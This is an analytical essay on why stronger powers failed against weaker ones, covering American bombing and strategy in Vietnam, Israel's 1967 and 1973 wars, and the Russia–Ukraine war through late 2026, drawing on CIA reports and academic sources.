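North Vietnam treated the Ho Chi Minh Trail as a permanent construction project. Weapons and Warfare describes nearly 500,000 peasants working on it full or part time in 1964, and ten roads for every main route. Crews removed pontoon bridges by day and put them back at night, and grew plants over bamboo trellises to hide the traffic. The army unit in charge, the 559th Group, had 24,000 men by April 1965. *Ho Chi Minh trail*, an encyclopedia article, lists six lorry, two bicycle, one boat and eight engineer battalions.

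From 1966 to 1973, American aircraft dropped about 1.76 million tons of bombs on southern Laos, compared with less than 1.5 million tons on all of Europe in the Second World War. Most of the bombs were aimed at the Ho Chi Minh Trail. But when a bomb cratered one road, traffic used another until engineers filled the hole, and by the time supplies reached Laos they had been split into small loads scattered over hundreds of miles.

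Ground troops might have cut the roads, but the United States never sent a large force of its own into Laos. South Vietnamese troops tried to cut them in February 1971 and withdrew within two months.

The evidence on how many soldiers and supplies reached the South is mostly indirect. In 1966, despite the bombing, about three times as many soldiers came south as the year before, and the CIA judged the supplies reaching them adequate. In 1972 and 1975 the North supplied whole divisions with tanks. Disease may have been as dangerous as aircraft to soldiers on the march south. Between 10% and 20% of them reportedly died on the way, largely of malaria.

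### Rolling Thunder

Operation Rolling Thunder, the bombing of North Vietnam, ran from March 1965 to the end of October 1968. Two of its aims, according to the CIA's *Rolling Thunder*, were to do enough damage that Hanoi would stop supporting the war in the South and to raise morale in Saigon. The White House apparently expected results within weeks. The bombing soon led to a ground war, beginning with the first American combat troops, who landed in March 1965 to guard an air base at Da Nang. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Rolling Thunder*, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara later said that the air campaign had "unexpectedly triggered" their arrival.

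Pilots soon ran short of worthwhile targets. The share of sorties flown against fixed sites on the military's target list, such as bridges and depots, fell from more than 30% in 1965 to under 3% in 1966. Most of the rest were patrols in search of lorries, trains and boats, largely in the far south of the country. Attacks on the main fuel depots, which began in June 1966, destroyed the storage but did not stop fuel imports. Most modern industry remained off limits.

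*The Effectiveness of the Rolling Thunder Program in North Vietnam*, a November 1966 CIA report later published by the State Department, estimated that each dollar's worth of bomb damage cost the United States $6.80 in 1965 and $8.70 in the first nine months of 1966. The damage came to $65 million and $95 million respectively, so the United States spent about $1.3 billion to do $160 million of damage. Over the same two years, North Vietnam's allies sent it roughly $800 million in aid, about five times the value of the damage.

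The CIA's *The Effectiveness of the Air Campaign Against North Vietnam* explains that these ratios compare the direct cost of flying, bombs and lost aircraft with the cost of restoring whatever the bombs hit. They leave out the labour that North Vietnam had to divert, which was probably the campaign's largest effect. By late 1966 some 70,000 soldiers were working on air defence and related tasks, and 220,000 people were repairing and dispersing facilities full time, with another 100,000 part time. But Chinese troops made up for some of the diverted labour, and the CIA concluded that North Vietnam's ability to support the war had improved since the bombing began. It saw no sign that the country's leaders were losing confidence.

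Bombing can ruin a war economy when the enemy makes its own weapons, but North Vietnam's weapons came from abroad. Some American commanders blamed the restrictions on targets and the slow escalation for the bombing's failure. Their criticism was fair when it came to trains and ships, but an unrestricted campaign would have faced the same basic difficulty.

At the end of 1965, McNamara gave the United States an even chance of success by early 1967. During 1967, Arreguín-Toft notes, he concluded that punishing North Vietnam until it gave in would amount to virtual genocide.

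### What the United States would not do

The United States wanted a non-communist South Vietnam that could survive. It did not aim to overthrow the government in Hanoi, and would have let that government keep the North if it stopped supporting the war in the South. These aims were limited, but American leaders thought them important enough to justify a very large effort.

*The War in Numbers* (2024), a chapter in a Cambridge history of the war, reports that American aircraft dropped 6.7 million tons of bombs on Indochina, more than twice what Britain and the United States together dropped in the European theatre in the Second World War. Only 13% of that tonnage fell on North Vietnam. Almost half fell on South Vietnam, the country the Americans were defending, because communist troops threatened American troops there.

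Other parts of the effort fell well short of what the country could have managed. Johnson never conscripted more than 382,000 men in a year, whereas President Truman had conscripted 552,000 in 1951, during the Korean War, from a smaller pool of young men. Johnson also decided against calling up large numbers of reservists in 1965. In February 1968 his senior military adviser, General Earle Wheeler, asked to raise the force in Vietnam from 506,000 to about 732,000. Johnson called up 24,500 reservists and ended the year with about 537,000 troops there.

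The most important limit for Hanoi was that American troops never invaded the North. Johnson did not want to repeat Korea, where American troops had advanced almost to the Chinese border in 1950 and a Chinese army had driven them back. According to HistoryNet, China planned to send only more supplies if the Americans occupied the southern part of North Vietnam, but to send combat units if they went further north or bombed southern China.

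Mao was cautious too. In January 1965 he told the American journalist Edgar Snow that his earlier statements about sending troops to Vietnam had been "empty talk". He began sending them that summer, but for defence and construction. Their presence made Johnson's fear more reasonable, since an American army marching on Hanoi would have met tens of thousands of Chinese soldiers.

An invasion might not have ended the war even if China had stayed out, since the French had controlled much of the North in the early 1950s and still lost to a guerrilla army. But the restriction gave North Vietnam, unlike Finland, a home territory that the enemy's army would not enter, however badly North Vietnam's own army did elsewhere.

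### How many deaths Hanoi would accept

On the ground, the Americans tried to kill enough communist soldiers that Hanoi would decide the war was not worth it. Their commander, General William Westmoreland, said in 1967, "We'll just go on bleeding them." In *The Search for the "Breaking Point" in Vietnam*, Mueller (1980) asked whether history gave the Americans reason to expect this to work.

The Pentagon counted 950,765 communist deaths between 1965 and 1974, but American officers had strong incentives to exaggerate, and many did. Mueller settled on 500,000 to 600,000, which was 2.5–3% of the 20 million people in the North and among its supporters in the South.

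Very few belligerents had accepted such heavy losses. In a standard data set of 100 international wars since 1816, hardly any of the hundreds of participants had lost even 2% of their people in battle. Most of the exceptions fought in the two world wars. Germany and the Soviet Union each lost about 4.4% in the second, while Japan surrendered after losing 1.4%. China and North Korea together had lost less than 0.2% when they settled for roughly the pre-war border in the Korean War. Mueller concluded that the Americans had made a reasonable mistake.

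Mueller's estimate of communist deaths may be too low. *The War in Numbers* points out that bombing, artillery and disease killed many soldiers whose bodies the Americans never saw, and that these deaths may have offset the invented ones in the American body count. The Vietnamese government now reports 1.1 million dead and 300,000 missing, though these round numbers are probably rough estimates. Mueller had suggested that the breaking point might be 4 or 5% of the population, or far higher, and 1.1 million is 5.5% of his population figure. If the official figure is about right, the communists kept fighting after losing more than 5% of their population.

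About 58,000 Americans died, or 0.03% of the US population. Even on Mueller's lower estimate, the communist side lost about 80 times as large a share of its population.

Mueller attributed this endurance largely to a disciplined organisation and to morale. Konrad Kellen, who studied interviews with prisoners for the RAND Corporation, found their confidence in victory astonishing. Leaders' promises to fight for twenty years are weaker evidence, because leaders say such things in most wars, as Johnson did in 1965 when he promised that Americans would not grow tired.

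Mueller found the losses puzzling partly because he thought North Vietnam could have stopped fighting without endangering its existence. Richard Betts, of the Brookings Institution, disagreed in a reply published with the article. The communists regarded the South as part of their own country, so for them unification may have been worth almost any losses. The Americans were fighting in a region that mattered much less to them than Europe did. Andrew Mack had already built a general theory on this difference in stakes.

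Betts also preferred to speak of "bending points". Each side reduced its efforts or demands when the toll of the war rose, rather than suddenly giving up its aims, and the North Vietnamese changed their timetable but not their goal. This fits the course of the war after 1967 better than a single breaking point does.

### The Tet offensive

At the end of January 1968, around the Tet new year holiday, communist forces attacked cities and towns across South Vietnam. They hoped the Saigon government would collapse and the population would rise up, but neither happened. In two months the attackers lost about 32,000 dead and 5,800 captured. The Viet Cong did much of the fighting and never recovered its former strength, so the North's regular army had to fight most of the war from then on.

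The effect on the countryside took longer to appear. American officials graded each village community by who controlled it. They classed 45% as reasonably secure for the government just before the offensive, 40% in May 1968 and 81% by January 1970. Officers tended to inflate these grades, but the change is too large for inflation alone to explain.

Tet nevertheless damaged the American war effort, because an offensive on that scale contradicted the official claims of progress the public had heard. During 1967 the military command in Saigon had kept its estimate of enemy strength down by dropping categories such as village militias from the count. It also undercounted the northern regulars, estimating about 56,000 for the end of January 1968, a figure it later revised to 93,500.

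The fighting continued after the attackers left the cities. An average of 403 Americans died in combat each week over the 21 weeks to late June. On 31 March Johnson announced that he would limit the bombing of the North and would not run for re-election. He offered no large reinforcement. Talks opened in Paris in May.

Tet limited the American commitment but did not end it. About three quarters of the war's bombs fell after Johnson's speech. Nixon took office in January 1969 and that year began withdrawing American troops and handing the ground war to the South Vietnamese army. After mid-1969, Hanoi mostly avoided large battles and waited for the Americans to leave.

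### The invasion of 1972

On 30 March 1972 North Vietnam sent 14 divisions, with 26 separate regiments and more than 200 tanks, into the South. Hardly any American ground troops were still in combat. South Vietnamese soldiers fought the ground battle, while Nixon resumed bombing the North and mined its harbours. The offensive failed after months of fighting. Estimates of North Vietnamese losses range from 50,000 dead to about 100,000.

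Air power did better against this attack than it had against the guerrillas. Tanks and heavy artillery use far more fuel and ammunition than light infantry, and an army that attacks cities has to gather where aircraft can find it. Most of the bombs fell on the battlefield in South Vietnam, where the tonnage dropped rose almost fivefold, from 113,000 in 1971 to 551,000 in 1972. The North received 216,000 tons in 1972, less than in 1967.

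The attack on North Vietnam's supplies had mixed results. CIA and DIA's *Communist Military and Economic Aid to North Vietnam, 1970-74* (1975), which counts more kinds of aid than the table above, estimates that economic aid fell from about $700 million in 1971 to about $430 million in 1972, when the ports were closed, while military aid rose from $315 million to $750 million. Weapons could come overland through China, and the Chinese laid a 159-kilometre pipeline that had carried 41 million gallons of fuel by February 1973. In May 1972, after years of trying, American aircraft destroyed the bridge at Thanh Hoa, but the North Vietnamese had another crossing 200 yards away and had rebuilt the bridge by July.

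By October both sides had agreed on the outline of a settlement. The talks then stalled, and in the second half of December Nixon ordered Linebacker II, the heaviest short bombing campaign of the war against the North. It dropped about 20,000 tons in eleven days, mainly around Hanoi. Sir Robert Thompson, a British expert on counterinsurgency, believed that at that moment North Vietnam "would have taken any terms", noting that it had used up its anti-aircraft missiles. Shao and Zhang also argue that the bombing played a major part in bringing Hanoi back to the talks.

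Thompson's claim is hard to accept because the agreement of 27 January 1973 allowed North Vietnamese troops to stay in the South, which the United States had long opposed. The December bombing may have hastened Hanoi's signature, but it did not reverse this concession, the most important the United States made. Mueller adds that the North had recovered from each earlier escalation, so its running out of missiles was poor evidence that it was about to give up.

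### From the agreement to the fall of Saigon

The ceasefire soon broke down. Nixon had secretly promised South Vietnam's president, Nguyen Van Thieu, that the United States would retaliate if the North violated the agreement, but in 1973 Congress prohibited further American military action in Indochina. It then cut aid to Saigon. Military aid for fiscal year 1975 was $700 million, and Congress did not grant the extra $300 million President Gerald Ford requested.

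Communist military aid to North Vietnam in 1974 was only about $400 million, still less than Saigon received. CIA and DIA analysts warned against this comparison. South Vietnam had to defend its population and territory everywhere, which took about twice as many troops as the North had in the South. The North could choose where to attack and concentrate its forces there. Saigon's army needed aircraft and lorries to respond, and the Americans had trained it to rely on firepower. It ran low on ammunition and spare parts when money was short.

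Saigon was also weaker than it looked. On paper, it had 1.09 million men under arms at the end of 1972, but commanders left missing soldiers on their lists, invented others, and pocketed the pay. Westmoreland guessed that such "ghosts" made up 10% of the force, and another American adviser guessed 20%.

The American intelligence assessment *The Likelihood of a Major North Vietnamese Offensive Against South Vietnam* (May 1974) judged that even with less American aid, South Vietnam would fall only to major military action. By the middle of that year, the North had its strongest force yet in the South.

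The offensive that ended the war came in 1975. It was a conventional invasion, although many people remember the war as a guerrilla victory. Thieu ordered a retreat to a shorter line that his army could defend more easily, and the retreat turned into a rout. The speed of the collapse seems to have surprised Hanoi, which had expected a longer and harder campaign.

### Did American opinion decide the war?

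American forces won most of the large battles, and their government withdrew under political pressure, so the United States is often said to have lost the war at home. But public opinion depended partly on what happened in Vietnam. Mueller (1984), in *Reflections on the Vietnam Antiwar Movement*, found that support for the Korean and Vietnam Wars fell in the same way as American casualties rose. The Vietnam War became less popular than the Korean War only after it had killed and wounded many more Americans. The Korean War had no comparable protest movement and very little television coverage, so casualties probably mattered more than protest or television. North Vietnam could keep causing those casualties only because it had replacements and outside supply.

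Public opinion also does not explain why the United States failed to win between 1965 and 1967, when most Americans still supported the war. Johnson ruled out an invasion of the North mainly because he feared China. In 1966, well before Tet, the CIA found that bombing had not weakened Hanoi's war effort.

The contrast between 1972 and 1975 is better evidence for the popular explanation. The North attacked with a large conventional army both times. It failed in 1972, when American aircraft supported the South, and succeeded in 1975, when American domestic politics kept the aircraft away. More American aid and a credible threat of bombing might well have saved Saigon that year.

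By mid-1974 Hanoi had replaced its losses of 1972 with Soviet and Chinese weapons, and it could have done so again after another defeat. Without an invasion of the North or an end to that aid, South Vietnam's survival depended on the United States being ready to send its bombers back for as long as Hanoi was willing to keep attacking.

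## Israel in 1967 and 1973

In June 1967 Israel defeated Egypt, Jordan and Syria in six days and occupied the Sinai peninsula, the Gaza Strip, the West Bank and the Golan Heights. On 6 October 1973 Egypt and Syria attacked to retake the Sinai and the Golan. They did well for about three days, but Israel recovered and was winning on both fronts when the fighting stopped on 25 October. Israeli forces were much more skilful than their opponents in both wars, but their skill helped them far less at the start of the 1973 war.

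### Was Israel the weaker side?

| | Israel, 1967 | Egypt, Syria and Jordan, 1967 | Israel, 1973 | Egypt and Syria, 1973 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 2.7 million | about 39 million | 3.3 million | about 42 million |
| Troops | 264,000 | 290,000 | about 400,000 | 800,000 or more |
| Tanks | 800 | about 2,500, with other Arab forces | about 1,700 | about 2,900 |
| Combat aircraft | 196 | 560–650 | 424–445 | 760–880 |

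Israel had less than a tenth of its opponents' population in both wars. In 1967 it mobilized almost a tenth of its people, about the same share as Finland in 1940, so it nearly matched the three Arab armies in troops. It still had far fewer tanks and aircraft.

Israel's opponents were not industrial powers like the Soviet Union or the United States. Egypt's total output in 1967 was perhaps one and a half to two times Israel's, depending on the currency conversion, but Israelis produced five to eight times as much per head. On Beckley's measure, which multiplies total output by output per head, Israel scores between two and six times as high as Egypt. Neither side made most of its own heavy weapons. Israel bought aircraft from France and later from the United States, while the Soviet Union armed Egypt and Syria.

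Arreguín-Toft lists both wars among those the stronger side failed to win, and by his index of population and troops the Arab side was stronger. Yet in the same article he gives Egypt's 1973 attack as an example of a limited-aims strategy, which he says weak states mostly use when they start wars against strong ones. That makes Egypt the weak side. Both views are reasonable, because Israel had fewer people and weapons but a richer economy and a better army. Its wars are good evidence about skill against larger numbers in a short war, but poor evidence about long wars against an enemy with more factories.

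### The air strike of 5 June 1967

In May 1967 Egypt moved troops into the Sinai and closed the Straits of Tiran, Israel's outlet to the Red Sea. Israel struck first, with an air attack it had rehearsed for years. *Air Superiority and Airfield Attack* (Blustone and Peak, 1984) reconstructs the attack partly from what the Israeli air commander, Mordechai Hod, told American officers in 1968. Hod sent about 160 aircraft against ten Egyptian airfields and may have kept only twelve to defend Israel.

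Israeli reconnaissance aircraft had photographed the Egyptian bases regularly, and pilots attended weekly briefings on their own targets. They practised on mock airfields, most recently two weeks before the war. Israeli intelligence knew the Egyptian air force's daily routine. Since mid-May, Egyptian fighters had stood ready or flown patrols from dawn, when Egypt expected an attack, and the last patrol usually landed before seven. Hod set the attack for 7:45 Israeli time, 8:45 in Egypt, when the morning mist over the Nile Delta had usually cleared and many Egyptian officers were on their way to work.

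Field Marshal Amer, who ran the Egyptian armed forces, was flying to the Sinai with the head of the air force when the attack began. Egyptian gunners there had orders not to fire at any aircraft, to protect the two men. Their plane could not land until ninety minutes after the attack started. The Israelis called the timing luck, though an Egyptian journalist suspected that they had broken a code.

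Many of the attackers flew west over the Mediterranean and then turned towards Egypt. They kept radio silence and flew at thirty to fifty feet to stay below Egyptian radar. Four aircraft at a time attacked each airfield. They bombed the runway first so that nothing could take off, then made three passes, firing cannon at parked aircraft. They left after about seven minutes, and four more arrived about a quarter of an hour later. The attacks on each field continued for more than an hour.

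The first groups were meanwhile flying home to refuel and rearm, which by most accounts took Israeli ground crews less than ten minutes. Egyptian crews needed two hours, and Egyptian planners had assumed that an Israeli aircraft could fly only two missions a day. That assumption was badly wrong for the first morning, though it may have been about right for the whole war, since Blustone and Peak's figures imply about 2,100 Israeli missions, or slightly under two a day for each aircraft.

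| Israeli time | Target | Arab aircraft Israel claimed or reportedly destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| 7:45–9:05 | Ten Egyptian airfields | 197 |
| 9:15–10:35 | Egyptian airfields, including three new targets | 107 |
| 12:30 | Luxor, in southern Egypt | 16 |
| 12:45–13:00 | Two Jordanian airfields | 29 |
| 13:00–15:45 | Five Syrian airfields | 53 |
| 15:00 | An airfield in western Iraq | 9 |

These figures add up to 411. Israel announced 387 that evening and 410 two days later. It lost 19 of its own aircraft on the first day. In August the CIA (1967) could count only 256 of the 452 aircraft that Israel claimed for the whole war, or up to 70% of them after allowing for air combat. It had not been able to check every airfield, and it had a report that Egypt had repaired, or soon would repair, about 100 aircraft. The damage still gave Israel control of the air by nightfall on the first day.

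The CIA's *Analysis of Israeli Destruction of Arab Air Forces* found that ordinary cannon fire explained most of the damage to aircraft, and it attributed the success to good flying and intelligence. Newspapers credited a secret Israeli bomb, and Blustone and Peak report that Israel did use a new rocket-driven bomb on some runways.

### Surprise and exposed aircraft

Cannon fire could destroy so many aircraft because they stood in the open with full fuel tanks, sometimes wingtip to wingtip. Egypt's large bombers had walls around them but no roofs. Soviet inspectors had warned ten days before the war that Egyptian aircraft stood too close together. The head of the Egyptian air force nevertheless estimated that an Israeli first strike would destroy at most a fifth of them.

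The attack also depended on surprise. Fighters already in the air could have caught the Israeli aircraft while they were low and heavy with bombs, and even half an hour's warning would have let many of the targeted aircraft escape to distant bases. Israel had only four main military airfields and almost nothing in reserve to protect them.

Israel would probably have won the air war without surprise, but more slowly. Before the war, American intelligence agencies estimated that Israel would need 24 to 48 hours to gain control of the air if it did not strike first. The strike therefore gained Israel a day or two and probably saved it many aircraft. That time mattered because Israel could not keep so much of its workforce in uniform for long and expected outside powers to stop the war soon.

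Israeli troops broke through the main Egyptian positions in the Sinai during the first day and night, while most of their air force was busy elsewhere. On 6 June Amer ordered a general retreat, and Egyptian columns crowded into a few mountain passes. The CIA concluded that aircraft did nearly all the damage at the Mitla Pass, while Israeli ground forces blocked soldiers trying to escape on foot. But in the war as a whole, the CIA thought, tanks and other ground forces had destroyed most of the Arab armour. Air control made the defeat faster and more complete, but the Israeli army was already winning.

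### What Egypt changed

Israel had planned for a short war and did not attack Egypt's aircraft repair shops and depots. Egypt could therefore rebuild its air force as quickly as the Soviet Union delivered new aircraft. By December 1967 it was also building concrete aircraft shelters. It reportedly built about 450 shelters and at least thirteen new airfields.

Egypt could protect its aircraft with shelters, but it needed anti-aircraft missiles to protect its army from Israeli air attacks. Its first attempt failed. During the War of Attrition, fought through raids and bombardments across the Suez Canal, Israeli aircraft destroyed about four fifths of Egypt's air defences by April 1970. The Soviet Union then sent newer missiles, 150 fighters and its own crews to operate them. Israel lost several of its new American Phantom jets to the missiles that summer. When a ceasefire began, Egypt and the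 Soviet Union moved about ninety missile sites up to the canal.

The Israelis knew about the shelters and the missiles but still expected to win easily. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Yom Kippur Airlift* (2016) quotes Yitzhak Rabin, the army's chief of staff in 1967, who wrote in July 1973 of a "widening gap of military power in Israel's favor". Israeli military intelligence rated the chance of war as very low.

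On 5 October 1973 the air force commander, Benjamin Peled, asked to strike first. The chief of staff refused. By the next morning he had better evidence that an attack was coming and asked the prime minister, Golda Meir, for permission himself, but she refused too. A first strike would have been politically damaging, probably above all in Washington. It was also likely to achieve much less than in 1967, because the Arab aircraft had shelters and bombing the armies massed at the front would delay them only a few hours.

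### Missiles at the canal

Egypt attacked across the Suez Canal that afternoon. Its engineers used water pumps to cut gaps in the high sand bank on the Israeli side, and its infantry went round the forts, which held only about 450 Israeli soldiers. Within days about 100,000 Egyptians had crossed. They advanced about ten kilometres and dug in, because their missiles could not protect them from aircraft beyond that.

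The Egyptian infantry carried rocket-propelled grenades, which worked at a few hundred metres, and the Soviet Sagger missile, which could hit a tank nearly three kilometres away. The Sagger's operator steered it through a wire that unrolled behind it and had to watch the target for up to half a minute, so artillery or machine-gun fire could easily make him miss. But Israel had neglected artillery and infantry after fast tank attacks with air support worked so well in 1967. On 8 October an Israeli division attacked the Egyptian positions almost entirely with tanks, and failed. By the next day, Israel had lost 49 aircraft and 500 tanks, 400 of them on the Egyptian front, according to the Nixon Foundation's *Operation Nickel Grass* (2014).

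The missile screen was less deadly than these losses suggest. Arab batteries fired about 2,100 large missiles during the war, shooting down 40 Israeli aircraft and about 45 Arab ones. Over the whole war, Israel lost about one aircraft per hundred missions, compared with 1.9 in 1967. But the missiles did make it dangerous for Israeli aircraft to help the army at the canal in the first few days, when it most needed help.

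### How Israel held the Golan

Syria attacked the Golan Heights at the same time, with an army that had about 1,200 tanks, while Israel had about 180 there. The Golan is about 25 kilometres deep, and Israeli towns lie just below it, so the defenders had no room to retreat.

In the northern half the Israelis had good ground. An anti-tank ditch and minefields held up the Syrian tanks, which bunched together at the few crossings, and Israeli tanks fired on them from prepared ramps on higher ground. One brigade held there for four days, though it had few tanks left by the end. The south was more open, and Syrian tanks broke through there on the first night, almost destroyed the brigade in their way, and came within a few kilometres of the edge of the heights. Israeli reservists reached the front in small groups from about midnight, often in whichever tanks were ready, and stopped the Syrian advance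 on 7 October. By 10 October the Syrians were back where they had started.

Israel also switched its aircraft to the Golan on the morning of 7 October, cutting short an attack it had just begun on Egypt's air defences. Two days later it bombed the Syrian military headquarters in Damascus, and Syria reportedly moved some missiles back from the front to protect the capital. On 11 October Israeli troops attacked into Syria while aircraft bombed eight Syrian airfields. Syrian aircraft were protected by their shelters but could not use the cratered runways. Syria flew 24 attack missions that day, down from a daily average of 132.

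### Across the canal

Syria's defeat put pressure on Egypt to do more. On 14 October, against the advice of some of its generals, Egypt sent its tanks forward beyond the missile cover. It lost 200 or more of them, while Israel lost a few dozen. Israeli crews had spent the week learning to deal with the Sagger, and now the Egyptians were attacking in the open.

The following night Israeli troops crossed to the west bank of the canal through a gap between Egypt's two armies. Israeli artillery had already destroyed at least four missile sites. The troops destroyed more, which allowed aircraft to help them advance to further sites. Eventually 44 of the 62 sites near the canal were gone. Israel lost 34 aircraft on the Egyptian front in the first four days of the war but only 14 there in the rest of it, although it flew about three quarters of its attack missions on that front in the later period.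 Blustone and Peak attribute the lower losses to better flying tactics and electronic jamming as well as the destruction of the sites.

By 24 October the Israelis had surrounded the Egyptian Third Army, about 30,000 men or more, on the east bank.

### Did the American airlift save Israel?

The United States and the Soviet Union both supplied their allies by air during the war. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *October 14, 1973* compares the two operations:

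| | American airlift to Israel | Soviet airlift to Egypt and Syria |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | 14 October to 14 November | 40 days, from about 10 October |
| Cargo | 22,395 tons | 15,000 tons |
| Flights | 567 | 935 |
| One-way distance | 6,450 miles | 1,700 miles |

Boyne (1998), in *Nickel Grass*, thought the American operation deserved its name, "the airlift that saved Israel". William Clements, the US deputy defence secretary, said more modestly that the resupply reached about 1,000 tons a day within three days and helped prevent a serious shift in the regional balance of power (reproduced in the Institute for Palestine Studies' *The US Arms Supply to Israel during the October War*).

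The dates count against Boyne's account. By 14 October, when the airlift began, Israel had already driven the Syrians off the Golan and was defeating Egypt's last big attack. *Airlift Operations of the Military Airlift Command*, a 1975 report by the auditors of the US Congress, found that only 39% of the cargo, about 8,800 tons, arrived before the ceasefire of 24 October. A transport aircraft could carry only one or two tanks, so the airlift could not quickly replace the hundreds Israel had lost. Israel's own airliners carried another 5,500 tons from the United States, and Clements said they were especially useful in the early days.

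The airlift probably did change how Israel fought after the 14th. An army that expects more shells can fire the ones it has, and the crossing used a great deal of ammunition. The United States also sent replacement combat aircraft, which are not counted in the airlift's tonnage because they flew to Israel themselves. Without American help, Israel might have stopped at the canal and would have been much weaker in a longer war, but it would very probably have survived. Arab oil producers responded to the American help with an embargo on the United States.

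### What Sadat wanted, and why the war stopped

Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, planned to take a strip of the Suez Canal's east bank and hold it long enough to force the superpowers to arrange a settlement, because years of diplomacy had failed to move Israel. He did not plan to destroy Israel or retake the whole Sinai by force. The plan suited his army, which could prepare the crossing in detail and then defend from behind its missiles instead of fighting the kind of mobile battles it had lost in 1967. Syria wanted the Golan back quickly, and Sadat had let the Syrians believe that he would advance further than he intended. Egypt's attack of 14 October, meant partly to help them, gave up the main advantage of his plan.

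The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a ceasefire, and the UN Security Council called for one on 22 October 1973. It broke down within hours, and Israel used the next two days to finish encircling Egypt's Third Army. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, then warned Washington that he might send troops unilaterally. The United States put its forces on alert, but it also pressed Israel to stop and to let food and water through to the trapped army. Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, wanted Egypt to come out of the war able to negotiate.

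Egypt therefore gained much more from the war than its battlefield position would suggest. Israel pulled back from the canal in 1974, signed a peace treaty with Egypt in 1979, and by 1982 had returned all of the Sinai except one disputed strip. Sadat's limited aims helped, since Israel could give him what he wanted without endangering itself. The superpowers also helped, because they had their own reasons not to let either side lose completely. Syria, which fought in the same war, did not get the Golan back.

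### Why the armies differed so much

In *Armies of Sand* (2019), the former CIA analyst Kenneth Pollack examined the record of Arab armies since 1945 and gave culture more weight than Soviet military doctrine, political interference or economic underdevelopment in explaining their poor results. In his view, Arab schools and families taught people to defer to authority and not to improvise, and armies reinforced the habit, so junior officers waited for orders when a battle departed from the plan. Blustone and Peak recount an incident from 1967 that is consistent with this. After the first Israeli attack on the Cairo West airfield, a Soviet adviser told Egyptian pilots to fly three undamaged aircraft to safety. They refused because they had no orders, and fifteen minutes later the next Israeli group destroyed the aircraft.

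Political interference would explain the story equally well, because pilots in an air force that punishes initiative also wait for orders. Risa Brooks, a political scientist, compared Egypt's two wars in a chapter of *Creating Military Power* (2007) and put more weight on relations between politicians and officers. In 1967 Amer was a rival of President Nasser and controlled the army through loyal appointees, so the government got poor advice. Nasser removed him after the defeat, and by 1973 Sadat had firm control and more competent commanders. The high command's performance changed a great deal in those six years, when culture can hardly have changed much.

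Pollack answers that the high command planned the 1973 crossing in such detail, and rehearsed it so often, that junior officers rarely had to decide anything. When Egypt departed from the plan on 14 October, the old problems came back. This is persuasive about Egypt's junior officers, but it doesn't show that culture caused their problems, since badly trained or frightened officers would do the same. The cultural explanation is also hard to reconcile with Hezbollah, a Lebanese Arab movement that fought Israeli armour with considerable skill in 2006.

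Stephen Biddle, another political scientist, explains results in battle mainly by how an army uses its forces, especially whether it can combine tanks, infantry and artillery and use cover. His explanation also applies to Israel. The Israeli tank crews who failed on 8 October were among the best trained in the world, but they attacked without infantry or artillery support. A week later the same army was using both properly again, and it won. Biddle's explanation is less helpful on why some armies learn to fight this way and others don't, which is what Pollack and Brooks disagree about.

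### How fast each side adapted

Egypt's aircraft were much safer on the ground within a few years. Israel destroyed about 390 Arab aircraft on the ground in 1967 and 22 in 1973. Other countries also learned from the 1967 strike, and RAND's *Snakes in the Eagle's Nest* reports that air forces around the world have since spent billions of dollars on shelters and other protection for their bases. The strike worked so well partly because few air forces had taken the danger seriously, and its success made it very hard to repeat against the same enemy.

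The missile screen took about three years and a large Soviet force to build, so Egypt could not have adapted this fast alone. Israel found a way through it in about ten days. It could do this because its officers were used to changing plans mid-battle, and because it still had enough troops and aircraft after the first week to try something else.

By 1973 Egypt and Syria had found ways to fight that made Israeli skill matter less, but their forces were still less skilled. In air combat that year, Israel shot down 334 aircraft and lost 15.

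## Ukraine against Russia since 2022

Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, eight years after seizing Crimea and sending forces into the Donbas, the industrial region in the east. It failed to take the capital, Kyiv, and withdrew from the north within six weeks. Ukraine won back more land that autumn, and the front has moved slowly since. Russia still occupies about a fifth of the country. Ukraine, the weaker side, has survived so far, but the war could still end badly for it.

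### The war in late 2026

The front hardly moved in the autumn of 2026. Russian forces took about 140 square kilometres in October and lost 167, according to Critical Threats' *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, November 1, 2026* (2026), which carries the daily assessments of the Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank. *Putin's Army Gained Just EIGHT Square Miles in November* (Smart and Pfarrer, 2026) reports that the institute counted a net Russian gain of just under 20 square kilometres for November. Jomini of the West (2026), an independent analyst's newsletter, instead found small net Russian losses in six consecutive reporting periods up to 30 November, in *The Ground War Slowed. It Did Not Turn*. Both changes were tiny compared with 2025, when Russia took about 5,300 square kilometres, or 0.9% of Ukraine.

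The 2025 figure comes from Navot (2026), *החזית קפואה, המלחמה בוערת* ("The front is frozen, the war is burning"), an article for the Israeli news site Ynet that also collects estimates of losses. The Economist puts Russian deaths since 2022 at 374,000 to 500,000, and the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington puts Ukrainian deaths at 125,000 to 150,000. About three Russians have died for every Ukrainian, but Russia began with about three and a half times as many people, so each country has lost a similar share of its pre-war population, roughly 0.3%, whereas Finland lost a far larger share than the Soviet Union did. But millions of Ukrainians have fled abroad or live under occupation, so those who remain bear a heavier burden than Russians do.

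The air war has grown. Russia launched more than 1,400 attack drones on the night of 31 October, and it has attacked Ukrainian energy sites more than 2,100 times since mid-July. By early December it was also striking Kyiv in daylight, on three consecutive days according to *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, December 3, 2026* (Bern, 2026). American mediators brought the two sides together in Abu Dhabi on 10 and 11 November without a breakthrough. *Officials from Europe, Ukraine, US meet to align positions* (Fenbert, 2026) reports that the next round still had no date on 5 December.

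### Resources in 2022 and since

| | Ukraine, early 2022 | Russia, early 2022 | Ukraine, 2024–25 | Russia, 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 41 million | 145 million | perhaps 30 million under government control | 145 million |
| Annual output | $200 billion | $1.8 trillion | $190 billion | $2.2 trillion |
| Armed forces | 200,000 | 900,000, of whom up to 190,000 invaded | 880,000 | over 1.1 million, about 700,000 of them in the war |
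| Artillery guns | 1,176 | 2,433 | | |
| Rocket launchers | 1,680 | 3,547 | | |

Russia's economy was nine times as large as Ukraine's before the war and is now more than eleven times as large. But the gap in troops has narrowed, because Ukraine mobilised its reserves at once and Russia did not. On Arreguín-Toft's index of population and troops, Russia was about eight times as strong as Ukraine in 2022 and about three times as strong by 2025, which is below his threshold for an asymmetric war.

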